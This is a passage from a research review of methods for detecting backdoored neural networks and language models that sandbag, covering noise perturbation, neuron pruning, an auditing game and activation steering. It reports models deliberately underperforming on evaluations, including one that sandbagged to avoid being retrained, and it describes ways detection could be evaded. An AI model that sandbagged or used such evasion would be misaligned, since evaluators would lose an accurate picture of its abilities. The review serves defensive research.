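This failure makes sense because a source-specific backdoor has to recognise the stop sign as well as the sticker, so damage to the model's ordinary abilities probably disrupts the backdoor too. None of the seven attacks in PSBD's tests is source-specific, so PSBD may have the same weakness. TED++ leaves the model undisturbed and checks whether an image's activations stay close to those of clean images from layer to layer. It scored 0.998 against SSDT on CIFAR-10 but only 0.792 on Tiny ImageNet.

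### The trigger has to be in the data

PSBD, IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP test individual inputs, so they can detect a backdoor only if those inputs include a triggered one.

PSBD avoids this problem when the attacker poisoned the training data, because the dataset then contains the triggered images. It can't help if the attacker edited the weights directly, or if the supplier delivers the model without its data. IBD-PSC can block an attack when the attacker uses the trigger, but it can't show beforehand that the model is clean.

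Researchers have had to adapt these methods to judge a whole model. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) had no triggered images to work with, so it combined SCALE-UP's scores over a set of test images into one score per model. This changes what SCALE-UP measures, since the method is based on how triggered images behave. Tests designed for whole models instead use how a model misclassifies clean images under perturbation.

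### Counterparts in language models

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest language-model method to these, but it measures confidence without perturbing anything. It tracks the probability of each token as the model writes, and raises an alarm when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. In an ordinary answer, confidence usually drops at points where several continuations are plausible. It stays high throughout a planted sentence because the model was trained on that sentence so many times. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model is trained on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times.

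Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets. In their main tests, the planted output was a command that downloads and runs a script. Averaged over five attacks, the true positive rate was between 94.1% and 99.8%, depending on the model and dataset, and the false positive rate was between 1.4% and 18.6%. The lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate both came from a Qwen model answering commonsense questions, possibly because it had already trained on similar questions. ConfGuard added 0.4% to the running time, and a user can run it through any API that returns the top token's probability.

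This method depends on the attacker wanting fixed wording, however. All the planted outputs in these tests were set sentences. The method could miss a backdoor that makes a model write different insecure code each time, because the output might never contain a long run of near-certain tokens. It could also wrongly flag an untampered model that is reciting a standard software licence, which might produce such a run.

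BAIT, which Reese and colleagues describe, uses the same regularity without needing the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the tokens that follow stay unusually probable across many harmless prompts.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) record how the activations for a prompt's last token change from each layer to the next, and measure how unusual those changes are compared with 200 clean examples. If the changes are too unusual, the system refuses to answer. This method neither perturbs the model nor uses its confidence.

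They tested 56 combinations of model, attack and task. On average, 0.9% of triggered prompts got past the check on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.7% on a Gemma model, 1.3% on a larger Qwen model and 4.2% on a Llama model. They left one case out of each of the last two averages, on the grounds that the model also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts. About 77% of triggered prompts got through in each of those cases, and including them raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%. The method also blocked between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean prompts, against a target of 10%, which would be hard to accept in a product. An alarm doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor, because plainly worded harmful requests to clean models also set it off between 27% and 92% of the time.

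Only *LLMScan*, by Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), disturbs the model itself. It skips one layer at a time and records how much the raw score of the first output token changes. It also replaces each prompt token with a dash and measures the effect on the model's attention. A small classifier then learns to tell triggered prompts from normal ones, with an AUC between 0.93 and 1.00 across five attacks and four models. Skipping layers was consistently more informative than replacing tokens for three of the five attacks.

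Training that classifier requires examples of triggered prompts, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. The method is also slow, needing between 65 and 113 runs of the model per prompt by Min and colleagues' count. And because the classifier learns whatever difference separates triggered prompts from clean ones, its success doesn't show that the model's confidence stays steady under perturbation on triggered prompts, as it does on triggered images. None of these four methods tests this by applying dropout or noise to a backdoored language model and measuring the confidence shift on prompts with and without the trigger.

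## Detecting backdoored models by disturbing or removing neurons

An auditor who has a model but no triggered input can change the model's neurons and look at the mistakes it then makes on ordinary inputs. In a backdoored image classifier, the trigger activates neurons that push the prediction towards the attacker's target class. If changing the neurons has the same effect, the model should start to misclassify clean images as that class too, and the auditor can detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

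### Searching for a small, damaging change

Random noise may not activate the right neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead search for the small change that does the most damage. They use multiplicative noise (1 + δ for each neuron's weights, 1 + ξ for its bias) and solve

maximise L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

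L is the classification loss on clean images, which is large when the model gives the correct classes low probabilities. The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron has its own multipliers, and ε limits how much they can change the weights. With ε = 0.3, no neuron's weights can grow or shrink by more than 30%.

The search starts from random multipliers. At each step it calculates how the loss changes with each multiplier, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any that exceed the budget. Wu and Wang took 300 steps of size 0.001. In networks with batch normalization, they changed γ and β instead, because the normalization would cancel any scaling of a neuron's weights and bias together.

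The search was run on three 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifiers: one clean, one with a BadNets patch as its trigger, and one with an input-aware trigger, which differs from image to image. The target class in both backdoored models was aeroplanes. A larger budget caused more errors in all three models, but the backdoored ones always made more errors than the clean one at the same budget, and most of their errors were images misclassified as aeroplanes. The clean model's errors were also uneven, but leaned towards cats.

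The backdoor accounts for most of this effect, not the class imbalance that poisoning creates. BadNets moves images into the target class, so the poisoned training set had 7,250 "aeroplanes" and 4,750 images in each other class. To test whether this imbalance mattered, Wu and Wang trained a second clean model on real images in the same proportions. Under noise, its error rate was almost the same as the first clean model's, and it classified far fewer images as aeroplanes than the BadNets model did.

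Their explanation is that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images but easy to activate. For example, a neuron might output the sum of its weighted inputs and its bias if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If a clean image gives weighted inputs that sum to 2.0 and the bias is −2.1, the output is zero. Raising the weights by 10% and shrinking the bias by 10% gives 2.2 − 1.89 = 0.31, so the neuron activates without a trigger.

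### From noise to a verdict

Xu and colleagues built BAN on this search, but found that noise alone was too variable. Repeated searches on the same model gave quite different results, probably because each started from different random multipliers. They added a mask that separates the features a model needs for ordinary classification from the rest. The full procedure is:

1. Find damaging neuron noise with 30 steps of gradient ascent. This uses clean images equal in number to 1% of the training set. The budget ε is 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and falls to 0.1 for larger photographs.
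2. Take the features that enter the network's last layer, and find a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, that minimises

   loss using features × m − loss using features × (1 − m) + λ|m|

3. Run the clean images through the noisy network, multiplying the features by 1 − m.
4. Flag the model if a high share of the answers fall in one class.

In step 2, the first term favours a mask that keeps enough features to classify images correctly. The second favours leaving out features that lead to wrong answers, and the third keeps the mask small. Without the third term, the easiest solution is to keep every feature, which leaves none for step 3, because that step uses only the features left out of the mask. In a backdoored model, these should include the ones that lead to the target class. Applying the mask greatly reduced the accuracy of noisy backdoored models and had no effect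 on clean ones.

The mask depends heavily on λ. In one CIFAR-10 model, the mask's total was 7,898 out of a possible 8,192 when λ was 0.7, and 597 when λ was 0.8. Xu and colleagues use 0.75. They choose it based on the mask's size, which doesn't require knowing whether the model has a backdoor. An auditor would probably have to choose λ again for a different architecture.

Some backdoors shift every class to the next one instead of having a single target. For these, the auditor applies step 4 to the images of each class separately.

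### A worked example

Suppose an auditor perturbs two ten-class models and tests each on 1,000 clean images, 100 from each class. Model A has a backdoor with "ship" as its target class, and model B has none.

| | A, no noise | A, with noise | B, no noise | B, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 50 | 400 | 50 | 200 |
| Errors that land in "ship" | 5 (10%) | 280 (70%) | 5 (10%) | 22 (11%) |
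| Errors that land in "cat" | 8 (16%) | 24 (6%) | 8 (16%) | 70 (35%) |

Ship errors more than quadruple in model B, but only because the noise causes more errors overall. They stay near 10% of all errors, while in model A they rise to 70%.

The auditor doesn't know that "ship" is the class to check, so they calculate the share for all ten classes and take the largest. For model B, the largest is 35%, for cats. An auditor who assumed that a clean model's errors spread evenly across classes would flag model B. A fair test compares this share with the largest share that known clean models reach under the same noise.

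Xu and colleagues report a similar contrast for two small four-layer networks. After the full BAN procedure, the backdoored network put 3,607 of 5,000 clean images in the target class, and the clean network put 419 there. These counts include correct answers as well as errors, and both networks were only about 50% accurate to begin with.

### How well BAN works

The main test covered three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 models of each architecture for each attack. The main comparison method, BTI-DBF, tries to reconstruct the trigger. On one architecture, the original version detected only 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of the 20 Blend models. Xu and colleagues found that it lacked a penalty on the size of its mask, so they added one and used the repaired version for the comparison. The table gives the number of models each method flagged.

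| Models (60 in each row) | BAN | BTI-DBF, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 9 |
| BadNets | 59 | 53 |
| Blend | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 59 | 48 |
| Input-aware trigger | 59 | 54 |
| Bpp (slightly reduced colour depth) | 58 | 50 |

BAN caught 290 of 300 backdoored models (97%), while BTI-DBF caught 87%. On Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, BAN caught all 40 backdoored models and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. BTI-DBF was also slower, taking about 1.4 times as long as BAN for a CIFAR-10 model and 5 times as long for an ImageNet one.

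BAN also resisted SSDT, the source-specific attack that IBD-PSC could barely detect. This may be because BAN examines the whole model rather than individual images.

The method raised no false alarms on 60 clean CIFAR-10 models, which is a good result, though the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. The clean models also came from the same few architectures and training recipe. An auditor who downloads a model trained in some other way can't assume it will respond to noise as these models did.

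### Removing neurons

*Ablation sensitivity* is how much a measurement changes when a tester switches off part of a network. Much of the early evidence comes from attempts to remove backdoors rather than detect them.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rank the neurons in a network's last convolutional layer by their average activation on clean inputs. They remove the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by more than 4%. The removals fall roughly into three phases. At first neither accuracy nor the backdoor changes, because the removed neurons were inactive. Then the backdoor weakens while accuracy holds, and finally accuracy drops as well.

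The backdoor's success rate fell sharply only after the researchers removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Further training on clean data after pruning helped more. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
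| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning on clean data often fails on its own because it mainly changes the neurons that are active on that data, and the backdoor neurons are dormant. Pruning alone fails if the attacker expects it. The researchers built a backdoor that used the same neurons as the ordinary task, and in the face-recognition model, pruning didn't disable it until accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning worked well against this backdoor because clean images also activated its neurons.

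An auditor can't use Fine-Pruning to determine whether a model has a backdoor. A dormant backdoor neuron and a useless neuron both have an ablation sensitivity of about zero on clean images. Ablating them has different effects only on the attack's success rate, which an auditor can't measure without the trigger. Clean networks also keep their accuracy when they lose many neurons, which is why engineers prune them to save computation.

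Wu and Wang choose which neurons to remove by their response to damaging noise. They give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimise

α × (loss with masks) + (1 − α) × (loss with masks and the most damaging noise)

The method keeps the model accurate while making it less sensitive to noise, then removes every neuron whose mask value ends up below 0.2. In a small digit classifier, removing 2 of the 48 convolutional neurons cut the attack's success from 99.99% to 0.43%, while accuracy fell only from 99.34% to 99.04%. The results depend on which layer the neurons are removed from. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer of the same network worked less well and reduced accuracy to 92.48%.

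On CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, this method reduced the success rate of five of six attacks to below 1% and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Xu and colleagues couldn't reproduce one of these results. Wu and Wang had reduced the success rate of a Blend attack to 0.46%, but it stayed at 97.24% when Xu and colleagues tested the method with its default settings. The two groups used different noise patterns as the trigger, which may or may not explain the gap. The results also depend on the method's settings. At a budget of 0.4, the method reduced the success rate of Wu and Wang's Blend attack only to 31% when it used ten search steps instead of one, because too many neurons had become sensitive for it to pick out the right ones.

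### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), raise a neuron's activation instead of removing the neuron. They run the model on a clean image, vary one neuron's activation while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and record how each class's score changes. A neuron is suspicious if some activation level makes the same class's score jump on every image.

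To rank the neurons, ABS finds the smallest rise that each neuron causes in each class's score across the images. It then subtracts the second-largest of these minimums from the largest. A neuron that raises "cat" by 9 and "dog" by 8 scores 1, and probably detects a feature that the two classes share. A neuron that raises "cat" by 9 and no other class by more than 1 scores at least 8.

A high-scoring neuron may still detect a legitimate feature. For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, ABS therefore tries to construct an input pattern that activates the neuron without disturbing its neighbours. If adding the pattern to clean images makes the model assign most of them to one class, the model probably has a backdoor. The method needs only one clean image per class.

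The researchers tested 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones. The constructed pattern worked on 77% to 100% of images for the backdoored models, usually 100%. For most clean models the figure was much lower, but it reached 80% for a few CIFAR-10 classifiers. For some of these, the pattern looked like antlers because most of the deer in the training images had them, and adding antlers to other pictures made the classifier label those pictures as deer.

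*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that the released ABS code flags a model when the pattern works more than 88% of the time. With that cutoff, ABS would not flag the antler models, but it would also miss a backdoored traffic-sign detector that scored 77%. The clean detector for the same task scored 5%, so a cutoff based on comparable clean models would have caught the backdoored one.

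ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to produce the target class. An attacker could break this assumption by spreading the backdoor over a group of neurons, and testing groups would greatly enlarge the search. Even for single neurons, the computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so ABS would need a lot of computation for a large language model.

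### How far this carries over to language models

Xu and colleagues report that BAN detected all the backdoored models when they tried it on a small image transformer, so the transformer architecture that language models use is not in itself the obstacle. The harder problem is that BAN and ABS look for a target class. A chatbot's backdoor may produce different words each time, so its errors may not concentrate on a single answer. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that methods built around a fixed set of labels don't transfer easily to models that write free text.

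Even in language models with fixed labels, pruning has worked less well than in image classifiers. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of removing attention heads from BERT, an older language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. An attention head determines which other words affect how the model processes each word. The trigger, either an unusual sentence structure or a style such as biblical prose, made the model label negative reviews as positive.

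With the sentence-structure trigger, this happened for 41.7% of negative reviews after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.7% after the best pruning method. With the style trigger, the rate fell from 35.4% to 28.1%. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning lowered the rates to 33.4% and 28.2%, so pruning added very little.

Ablation has larger effects when researchers know the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that removing heads whose attention drifts in backdoored models improves accuracy on triggered inputs. It presents this as analysis and leaves a defence to future work. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaces the attention pattern of one head at a time with a uniform one in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model backdoored with the trigger "Current year 2024". It reports a "performance impact" of about 94.6% from a single head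 in a critical layer. An auditor without the trigger would not know which head to remove or what change to look for.

Li, Han and colleagues try to get around this with DeCNIP, a method that searches for tokens that act like a trigger by making the model treat harmful prompts more like harmless ones. It then removes the neurons most closely tied to that effect. In six open-weight models, removing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attacks' success rate by more than 95%, so an attack that had worked 60% of the time would work less than 3% of the time. The models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

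The search may not need to find the exact trigger, because backdoored models also responded to other words. But it relies on the backdoor unlocking harmful answers, so it could miss one that does something else. The removal figures also don't show how often the method would find "trigger" words in a clean model. An auditor would need to know that rate before treating such words as evidence of a backdoor.

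A more basic difficulty is that a language model's backdoor may share its neurons and heads with the model's normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pre-training. A trigger of three Latin words made a model switch from English to French or German. The researchers copied each attention head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the switch became. They then looked for the heads that encode the language of ordinary French and German text.

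Between three and six of the ten most important heads in each case were the same, far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting both triggered and ordinary German. For French, removing the shared heads had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because they had trained on so much French that it was close to their default language.

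In Fine-Pruning's image classifiers, by contrast, the backdoor neurons were dormant on clean inputs. If a backdoor shares heads with an ordinary ability, removing those heads damages that ability, and a search for unusual components may find nothing. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. The models could already switch languages, so the trigger only had to activate that ability, and the same could be true of a trigger for insecure code.

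None of these language-model studies tests whether disturbing neurons on ordinary prompts can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, so BAN's 97% detection rate is weak evidence that its method would work on a language model. Some detectors for language models have high reported accuracy, but they don't perturb the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used weight statistics to correctly classify every LoRA adapter in its test set, across three model families.

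## Testing language models for hidden ability with noise

Sandbagging is easier to detect with a perturbation test than a backdoor is, because the auditor doesn't need a trigger to elicit it. Tice and colleagues ran the main test of whether noise raises a sandbagging model's score. They used eight open-weight models with up to about 120 billion parameters.

### The noise sweep

Tice and colleagues ran five trials with different random numbers. In each trial, they started with the unmodified model, then added Gaussian noise to its weights at 100 strengths, with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. The model answered the same questions at every strength, and its best noisy score determined the trial's improvement ratio. They kept the highest of the five ratios.

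Suppose a model scores 40% without noise, and its best scores in the five trials are 42%, 40%, 58%, 44% and 62%. The improvement ratio is 62 / 40, or 1.55. An auditor who ran only the second trial would have seen no improvement.

In most tests, the researchers made the model sandbag by telling it to do badly. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and told Microsoft's Phi-3 models that the future of humanity depended on wrong answers. They also tested two password-locked models. For the normal version of each, they put the password in the prompt. They gave Mistral Large a reason to underperform without telling it to.

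The table shows some of the results. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. MMLU covers general academic knowledge, AI2 covers school science, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems that require written working.

| Model | Test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio, normal version | Ratio, sandbagging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
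| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | Prompt | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every pair. The difference was statistically significant in every pair the researchers tested more than once, which was all of them except Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large.

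The sandbagging prompts differed in length from the normal ones, which might have affected the results. To check, Tice and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts that differed only in the maximum percentage of questions it was told to answer correctly. The model's best score was about 75%. Whenever the limit was below 70%, noise improved the score by more than 10%.

A single trial was often enough to distinguish a sandbagging model from the normal version. On average, 82% of trials on a sandbagging model gave a higher ratio than every trial on the normal version. The figure was 96% for the school science questions but only 58% for GSM8K, perhaps because noise can spoil any step of a written solution.

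### Reading the improvement ratio

Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 mostly reflects a very low starting score, so it isn't necessarily the strongest result. No model can score above 100%, so a ratio of 10.3 means Phi-3-medium scored at most 9.7% without noise. A low starting score can produce a large ratio even when the gain is ordinary. For example, rises from 5% to 50% and from 50% to 95% are both gains of 45 points, but their ratios are 10 and 1.9.

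A score that low is suspicious even without a noise test. Random guessing on questions with four options gets about 25% right, so a model that scores below 10% must be able to identify many of the correct answers to avoid them. Noise could also raise such a score without revealing any ability. If it reduced the model to random guessing, a score of 9.7% would rise to about 25%, a ratio of 2.6. An auditor should therefore check both scores as well as the ratio, and confirm that the score with noise is clearly better than guessing.

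Tice and colleagues argue that the gains are distinctive enough that an auditor doesn't need a normal version of the model for comparison, which a real audit wouldn't have. But in their results, the average ratios for normal and sandbagging models nearly overlap. The highest for a normal model was 1.14, for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, and the lowest for a sandbagging model was 1.18, for Llama-3-8B on WMDP.

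Their classifier uses only this ratio, and they always tested it on a model left out of its training. Its 96.2% accuracy is an average over models, so Llama-3.1-70B's six results count as much as Llama-3-8B's 50. Counting every result equally gives about 95%. Only 20 of the 206 results came from password-locked models, so this figure mainly measures how well the classifier recognizes models that follow an instruction to do badly.

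### A model with a reason to underperform

The Mistral Large test is closer to the case that worries people most, in which a model sandbags without being asked. Tice and colleagues adapted a scenario that had led Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 to sandbag in earlier research. The system prompt instructs the model to perform as well as possible. The model then opens a documentation file and finds a note in which its developers warn that if it scores above 5% on arithmetic, they will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. It then receives one GSM8K problem.

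Mistral Large got 66.6% of 30 problems right in this setting, while two copies with added noise got all 30 right. Luck is a poor explanation, because a model with a two-in-three chance on each problem would get all 30 right about five times in a million. When the researchers reversed the note, so that a low score would prevent deployment, the ratio was only 1.08.

This is still only one case, which the researchers lacked the resources to repeat. The behaviour was fragile even without noise, as the model stopped sandbagging when they deleted a phrase reminding it that someone was monitoring its answers.

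One wrong answer also included the sentence "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range," so an auditor who read it could detect the underperformance without a noise test. The model never mentioned the note in the two perfect runs, which suggests that noise may have worked by making the model overlook it. If so, the result might not carry over to a model whose training makes it underperform, because there would be no note to overlook.

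*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction on a Qwen model, points to a similarly simple mechanism. A prompt told the model to be much worse at maths than usual, and it mostly complied by skipping the working and just writing an answer. Under noise, its accuracy closely tracked how often it showed its working, so the noise seems to have helped mainly by restoring step-by-step reasoning. In some cases a little noise lowered the score but more of the same noise raised it, so it is worth testing several strengths.

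### Noise in the activations

Noise added to activations has given weaker results. One researcher added random vectors to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B after the seventh of its 28 layers and looked for answers that the model would normally withhold. The noise helped in several simple cases:

- The model had picked an answer because of a small square that marked the correct option in earlier examples. With noise, it more often mentioned the square when asked to explain its choice.
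- A prompt from a four-year-old asked how Santa makes presents. With noise, the model more often admitted that Santa is fictional.
- The prompt told the model to answer like a toddler who can't count. Noise clearly improved its arithmetic when it answered immediately, but helped only moderately when it wrote out its reasoning.

The same researcher then tested a password-locked version of DeepSeek Math 7B on 32 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Noise gave no improvement at a temperature of 0, but the best of 100 random vectors gave a small improvement at a temperature of 1. The researcher also generated answers under noise and trained the model on the correct ones, but this never worked noticeably better than doing the same without noise.

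This seems to conflict with the ratio of 5 that Tice and colleagues found for a password-locked DeepSeek Math 7B, possibly the same model, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Tice and colleagues changed weights throughout the network, whereas the activation experiment added a vector at one layer. Competition problems also need longer solutions than grade-school ones, which gives noise more chances to cause a mistake. Tice and colleagues expected the effect to weaken on harder tests for this reason.

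The lock may have been weaker in Tice and colleagues' test. They say in one place that the DeepSeek model was trained to hide its ability on MATH, and in another that it was trained to hide its ability on GSM8K. If MATH is correct, they tested the model on problems easier than the ones it had learned to fail, and the lock may not hold as well on easier problems. The ratio of 5 could mean a rise from 4% to 20% or from 18% to 90%, so we can't tell from it how much ability came back. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

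Changing a model's activations can reveal its hidden ability if the change is well chosen. A vector found by a training algorithm rather than at random raised a password-locked model's score on MATH from 3% to 23%.

### A model trained to keep a secret

Noise did little to expose the secret in an audit of a language model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, rather than to hide an ability. They asked the model questions such as what might explain its odd behaviour. With noise in its activations, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its responses, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. At that rate, an auditor would need about 140 noisy responses to expect one disclosure, and would then have to recognize it among the others.

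One of the researchers has warned against reading too much into this result. The team had specifically trained the model not to reveal anything related to its goal, so it may have avoided the subject by something like reflex. Noise might expose a secret more easily if the model has to reason about how to keep it, much as alcohol impairs people's planning more than their reflexes. The team also tried only one form of noise, a single random vector added at every token in the middle layers, and other settings might have worked better.

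The reflex explanation would also fit the poor results on password-locked models, whose training teaches them directly when to fail.

### The auditing game

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew from the start which models were sandbagging. In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* described a blind test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran with two partner organizations. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

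The red team used password locks. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. Harmless models could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from. The red team could also give any model odd behaviors to mislead the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Throughout, they could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, which they knew was harmless. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

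| Model | What the red team had done | Sandbagging? | Blue team, phase one | Blue team, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives and repeat answer options | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate the 8-billion one | Yes, on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Made it sometimes switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
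| Oak | Trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to fail at hacking tasks, with Baobab's habits added | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Added 300 layers that do nothing to the 8-billion-parameter Llama | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the more extensive of the two sandbaggers. They were also almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, because they expected better answers from a model with 73 billion parameters. Yew was actually their own trusted reference model with extra layers.

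Their estimates were probably more extreme than their real beliefs, because winning required an estimate of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model. But the ranking would still have been poor without this rule.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match the output probabilities of a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The blue team did better in a practice game, where the sandbagging model had learned from deliberately bad answers and some of its errors were obviously intentional.

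Simple classifiers for detecting deception from activations gave Cedar high scores, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

### Training on one correct answer

The blue team's biggest success came from fine-tuning. For each test, they took one transcript of Claude Opus solving a problem that the suspect model usually failed, trained that model on it repeatedly, and used the version with the highest score. They hoped one example would be enough to remove sandbagging but too little to teach a harmless model anything.

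| Model and test | Before training | After training | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, hacking tasks | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak, hacking tasks | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (harmless), graduate-level science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B (harmless), reasoning | 61% | 71% | – |
| Baobab (harmless), noughts and crosses | 28% | 98% | – |

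Training restored at least as much performance as the password did in every sandbagging case. The blue team ran out of time before trying it on hacking tasks, and as a result they lowered their suspicion of Oak. The Oak result in the table comes from a later analysis.

But harmless models improved too. Their improvement at noughts and crosses is easy to explain because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. The 10-point gains on science and reasoning are harder to dismiss. The size of the gain was misleading even for Oak, a true sandbagger. Training raised Oak's score by 36 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training wasn't ability that the password lock had hidden.

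Training on a different test was less useful. It raised Cedar's scores on most tests, because Cedar sandbagged broadly, but had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score. It also raised the harmless Llama's reasoning score by 10 points.

One-example training is therefore good for removing sandbagging but unreliable for proving it. In many evaluations removal is enough, because the evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A regulator would also want to know whether a developer had deliberately trained a model to fail.

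### The noise test on the same models

The blue team did not use noise during the game. Researchers tried it afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so the results are not evidence that it would have worked in a blind test.

They added the noise through LoRA adapters and first checked their version on models prompted to sandbag. The improvement ratio for these models was typically about 2, in line with Tice and colleagues' findings. The effect was much smaller on Cedar and Oak, with an average ratio of 1.094 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tests where they performed well.

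That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but not much use to an auditor. The ratios varied widely, with standard deviations that appear to be about 0.12 and 0.08. If they roughly follow bell curves, a sandbagged test would have a higher ratio than a normal one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Many of the ratios on sandbagged tests would also fall below the 1.14 that Tice and colleagues measured for a normal Llama.

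Noise may have recovered the ability despite the low ratios. Cedar scored 75% on the reasoning test without the password and 90% with it, so full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. On that test and the science test, noise produced ratios as high as 1.25. Models prompted to get most answers wrong start much lower, so their ratios have far more room to rise.

A basic problem for the noise test is that a developer who wanted to hide a dangerous ability might need to lower the score only enough to stay under some regulatory threshold. Even if noise fully restored the score, the ratio would then be small, and an auditor could easily confuse it with the gains that noise gives harmless models. The institute's researchers suspect that those gains occur because the models weren't already performing at their best, though taking the best of many noisy runs also raises the ratio by chance.

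### Aiming at the mechanism

Random noise changes the whole model at once, but two studies from 2026 looked for the parts that cause sandbagging and changed only those.

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made each one sandbag by prompting it, by fine-tuning it with a password lock, and by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. They also used *circuit breaking*, which retrains a password-locked model so that its activations differ greatly from normal whenever the password is missing.

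At each layer, they averaged the activations from honest runs and from sandbagging runs and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction v along which the two differ most on average. The researchers then ran the sandbagging model and changed its activations h at one layer to

h + (t − h · v) v

where t is the average honest value along v. If the value along v is −3 in a sandbagging run and 2 in honest runs, the edit adds 5 units in that direction and leaves every other direction alone.

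The researchers measured recovery as the share of the gap between the sandbagging and honest scores that the edit closed. Apart from the circuit-broken models, an edit at a single layer closed at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 models, with a median of 96%.

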